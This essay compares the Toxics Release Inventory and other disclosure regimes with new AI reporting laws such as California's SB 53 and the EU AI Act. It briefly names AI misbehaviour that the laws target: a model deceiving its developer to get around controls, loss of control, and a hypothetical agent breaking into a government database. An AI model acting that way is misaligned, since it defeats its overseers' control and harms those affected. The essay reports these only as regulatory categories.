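According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, many legal scholars once called information rules the third wave of environmental law. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that the whole approach is a mistake because it fails so regularly that better design will not fix it. Disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies present them well, and readers find, understand and use them, and all of this rarely happens. Many people read poorly or struggle with numbers, and many would rather not study a complicated decision at all. Each new disclosure also competes with existing ones for people's attention. Someone might read one privacy policy carefully, but not the hundreds that arrive in a year. Lawmakers keep adding more disclosures because they look cheap and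 hardly anyone opposes them.

This argument is strong against disclosures that rely on an individual to read a document and make a better choice, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, its main examples. It is much weaker against the TRI, where a few specialists can read the data for everyone and a single reporter can use the database to embarrass a company statewide.

Disclosure can change what an organisation does even when outsiders make little use of the information. New York publishes death rates for heart surgery by hospital. Patients and insurers seem to have made little use of them, and hospitals with better results did not gain market share. According to studies that Fung and colleagues review, hospitals with very poor ratings still improved. Similarly, workers get little from chemical safety sheets, but in a federal survey 30 percent of employers said they had switched to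 less hazardous chemicals because of the information they received.

Relying on specialists works only if they exist and have a reason to do the work. In the documented cases where workers benefited from hazard information, they had a union to explain it, and more than 90 percent of private workplaces in the United States don't have one. Surgeons can respond to disclosure in harmful ways as well as helpful ones. In Pennsylvania, more than half of heart surgeons said published death rates had made them less willing to operate on the sickest patients.

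### Why some registers improve and others decay

A disclosure law usually starts as a compromise full of gaps, and companies get better at exploiting them. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure policies were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The policies that grew stronger had well-organised groups representing users, benefited at least some disclosers, and produced information people could understand.

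Company accounts meet all three conditions. Investors have money at stake every day and pay analysts to read the reports, and honest companies can raise capital more cheaply. Even so, as *Eighteen Major Cases* describes, the rules mostly improved after disasters and fell behind the market in between. Congress demanded more from brokers in 1970 after 160 firms failed, and rewrote much of the system in 2002 after Enron hid huge losses in entities it kept off its balance sheet.

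Lawmakers can also require later improvements in the original law. Congress ordered rollover ratings for cars in 2000, and the first ratings came from a simple calculation based on a car's width and centre of gravity. The law also required regulators to develop a driving test, which they introduced in 2004.

Environmental groups defend the Toxics Release Inventory, but few companies gain from reporting, and the figures are hard to interpret. Its scope has grown and shrunk as presidential administrations have changed.

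Section 313 requires EPA to publish the TRI reports, but not to estimate the health risks of the releases. An administration that wanted to weaken the TRI could stop producing risk estimates without changing the reporting rules, and EPA would still publish the totals in pounds every year. If Bae and his co-authors are right, the public would then lose the part of the system that did most to protect its health.

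## How closely do AI reporting duties follow this model?

Writers on AI policy often treat disclosure laws as a precedent but rarely mention the TRI. The closest personal link is Mary Graham, a co-author of *Full Disclosure*. Her *Disclosure Dilemmas* (2023) warns that AI transparency is no quick fix, and draws lessons from company accounts, car safety ratings and food labels rather than toxic chemicals. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise companies' reports, and left out railroads and banks. The rules improved over decades, as investors found the data useful and repeated crises pushed Congress to act. Graham expects AI rules to need the same long maintenance.

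Miranda Bogen, in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, comes closer to the TRI's subject, but she compares AI with environmental health regulation in general. Her main example is PFAS. Toxicologists at DuPont realised around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, but the company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals spread for decades before public research caught up. Bogen is mostly interested in who chooses the methods for measuring harm. She admits that the analogy is limited, because regulators face a reasonably finite set of chemicals, while developers keep releasing new AI models, and a minor change can make a model much more or less safe. This makes an AI register difficult to design, whereas EPA can list toluene on a form because a pound of it is the same at every plant in every year.

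Other proposals borrow from other fields. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) cites Fung, Graham and Weil but concentrates on securities and food labels. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) draws on healthcare, finance and aviation, and *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) draws on the practices of social media companies. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls its proposal a "targeted transparency framework", by which it means that the rules are aimed at the largest developers. Fung, Graham and Weil used "targeted" to mean that each disclosure should serve a specific purpose.

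### The laws

METR, a research group that tests AI models, summarises the four main laws in a guide updated in July 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Most large developers comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice that spells out the details. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly resemble California's law.

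The three state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack or a loss of control that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

| | TRI | Incident reports | Risk frameworks and model reports | Training compute |
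|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted? | Releases of listed chemicals | Serious harms and some losses of control | The company's own account of risks and precautions | Arithmetic used in training |
| Unit | Pounds | Events | None | Operations |
| Who sees it? | Anyone, plant by plant | A government agency | Anyone in the US; mainly the AI Office in the EU | Mainly the AI Office |
| How often? | Every year | Within 1 to 15 days | With each major model | When a model reaches the threshold |
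| Can readers compare companies? | Roughly | No | With difficulty | Only if companies publish the figure |
| Who checks? | EPA, rarely | No routine audit | Auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No routine audit |

### Incident reports

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The California law covers catastrophes, and deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a government database without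 hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it, because most of these categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

The EU Code sets its reporting deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days.

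These duties look more like EPCRA's accident notices than like the TRI. They quickly warn officials who may need to respond to a single event, but they give the public much less information. Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that from 2027 California will publish a report on the incidents, but will anonymise it. If one company were responsible for seven of the nine incidents in the first report, readers would not be able to identify it, so nobody could draw up the kind of worst-offender list that campaigners made from TRI data.

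The reports could still have an effect through government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned from outside experts, argues that incident reports would show officials what harms arise in practice and where existing regulators could step in. Bui thought the TRI worked mostly this way, but in her account the state and local governments acted on figures that their voters could also see.

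### Risk frameworks and model reports

The public learns far more about companies' plans than about their accidents. Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a framework on its website explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and works with outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new or substantially updated frontier model.

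The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) cites reporting that Google had already broken a voluntary 2023 commitment to publish reports on all its significant new models. CDT also warns that companies may have more incentive to break such promises as models become more capable, because they would lose more revenue by delaying a release.

Some assessments stay private. California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In the EU, companies send the full framework and model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

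Even the public reports are hard to compare. The TRI measures releases in pounds, which are a poor measure of danger, but every plant uses the same unit. If one AI company reports that its model gave "limited" help to novices planning a laboratory experiment, and another reports that its model scored 61 percent on a virology test, nobody can tell from this which model is riskier. Bogen makes the related point that when developers argue that a model is fit for release, it is often unclear how far their choice of test determined that conclusion in advance.

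The state laws allow fines for developers that break their own frameworks, up to $1 million per violation in California, whereas the TRI's statute, section 313 of EPCRA, punishes only reporting violations. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise little. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, therefore wants federal law to set minimum standards for the frameworks and require independent checks.

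Illinois will require AI developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028 and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. According to METR, the auditor will check whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. That is still much more checking than TRI reports received in the 1990s.

### Training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, as Kolt and colleagues describe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

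The amount of compute used to train a model now mostly determines who has to report. The EU's usual threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has reached the EU threshold. A company whose largest model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train therefore has duties in the EU but none under the state laws.

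The compute threshold in the AI laws, like the TRI's thresholds, uses a figure that companies already have in their records. But a paint factory that crosses the TRI threshold must also report how much solvent escaped. Compute is an input, like the solvent the factory bought, and the AI laws have no standard measure equivalent to the amount that escaped.

Guha and colleagues doubt that compute will remain a good guide even to what a model can do. Better algorithms let smaller models match the abilities of larger ones, and users can add abilities after release through extra training or software tools. Companies may also design models to stay below the threshold, as Nvidia made slower chips to stay under American export limits. The AI Office can respond by covering a model below the threshold or exempting one above it, much as EPA can order an individual site to report.

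Publishing each model's compute would at least give readers a common unit for comparing models. But journalists misread TRI totals as rankings of danger, and they could easily misread a list of the largest training runs the same way.

### What companies have disclosed so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't show that each company became more secretive. The scores also predate California's law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what a higher score on each question is meant to achieve.

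In November 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied a more demanding test, comparing what companies disclosed with what went wrong. It used 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These companies must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used AI models to sort the incidents and disclosed risks into 24 types, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event.

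In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 44.5 percent, it disclosed the risk both times. Companies disclosed the risk for the first time after only 5.2 percent of incidents. They reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as false information from a chatbot, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet's filings covered the kind of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Securities law bases disclosure on what matters to investors, and a harm spread across society may never cost the company money.

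Disclosure improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed falling from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But much of the text was generic, and the study counted even a general warning as disclosure. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. It tests disclosure to investors, so it can't show how well the new safety laws will work. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent, in which AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public.

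### Would the reports be any use?

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in laws that make developers disclose their training data. The first is to require information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs to search the training data, but California's AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. The second is to assume that companies will comply and tell the truth. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and a company that admits using copyrighted books may invite a lawsuit. Food labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model, have also been inaccurate. In a 1994 sample, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

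The third fallacy is assuming that accurate information will change what companies do. If every good model is trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects has no alternative to switch to. Shen and colleagues propose remedies that include a common format, a single website for all the reports, and support for journalists and researchers who can interpret them. The TRI already has a common format and a single website, and its history suggests that support for interpreting the data matters just as much.

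Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, also warns in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that disclosure mandates can backfire or produce information that isn't very useful, and that incident reports could open companies to litigation. He would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The state laws are already fairly narrow in this sense. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy group, replies that a well-designed system would reduce the litigation risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. A report would help a company that fixed a problem promptly, but it could be damaging evidence against one that did not.

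### Candour, secrecy and rare disasters

An AI company that reports an accident may be admitting wrongdoing, while a plant that reports a TRI release usually isn't, because most such releases are lawful. Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that few reporting systems both hold companies responsible and help everyone learn from mistakes. People report less when they expect punishment. In one survey, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

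Aviation has the best-known solution. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When American railways tried a similar scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, given how fiercely they compete.

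Compulsory reporting can work without that trust. Wei and Heim cite a study that found identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. They suggest running separate systems for learning and for accountability. California has combined compulsory reports with anonymous publication, which may give it neither the candid reports that the aviation system receives nor the public pressure that the TRI creates.

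Some details are also dangerous to publish. A developer that finds its model can help make a nerve agent can't safely post the questions and answers that showed this. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose giving information about training only to governments, and sharing information about risks and safeguards with outside experts and with developers that contribute reports of their own. This keeps dangerous details from being published, but the public has to trust the people who see them. Under the TRI, a company with a valid trade-secret claim can withhold a chemical's name but still has to report how many pounds it released.

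Rare catastrophes are even harder for a register to capture. Suppose one developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.2 percent chance. The first has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one, and the second has a 98 percent chance. If neither caused a catastrophe in that time, readers could tell almost nothing from their records about which company was ten times as dangerous.

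Near misses could provide earlier evidence because they are much more common than harmful events, up to 300 times as common by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report them, along with any evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities. California's rule on models that deceive their developers partly does this, since it can apply before anyone is hurt. But a count of near misses is useful only if companies look for them equally hard, because otherwise the developer with the best monitoring will appear to have the worst record.
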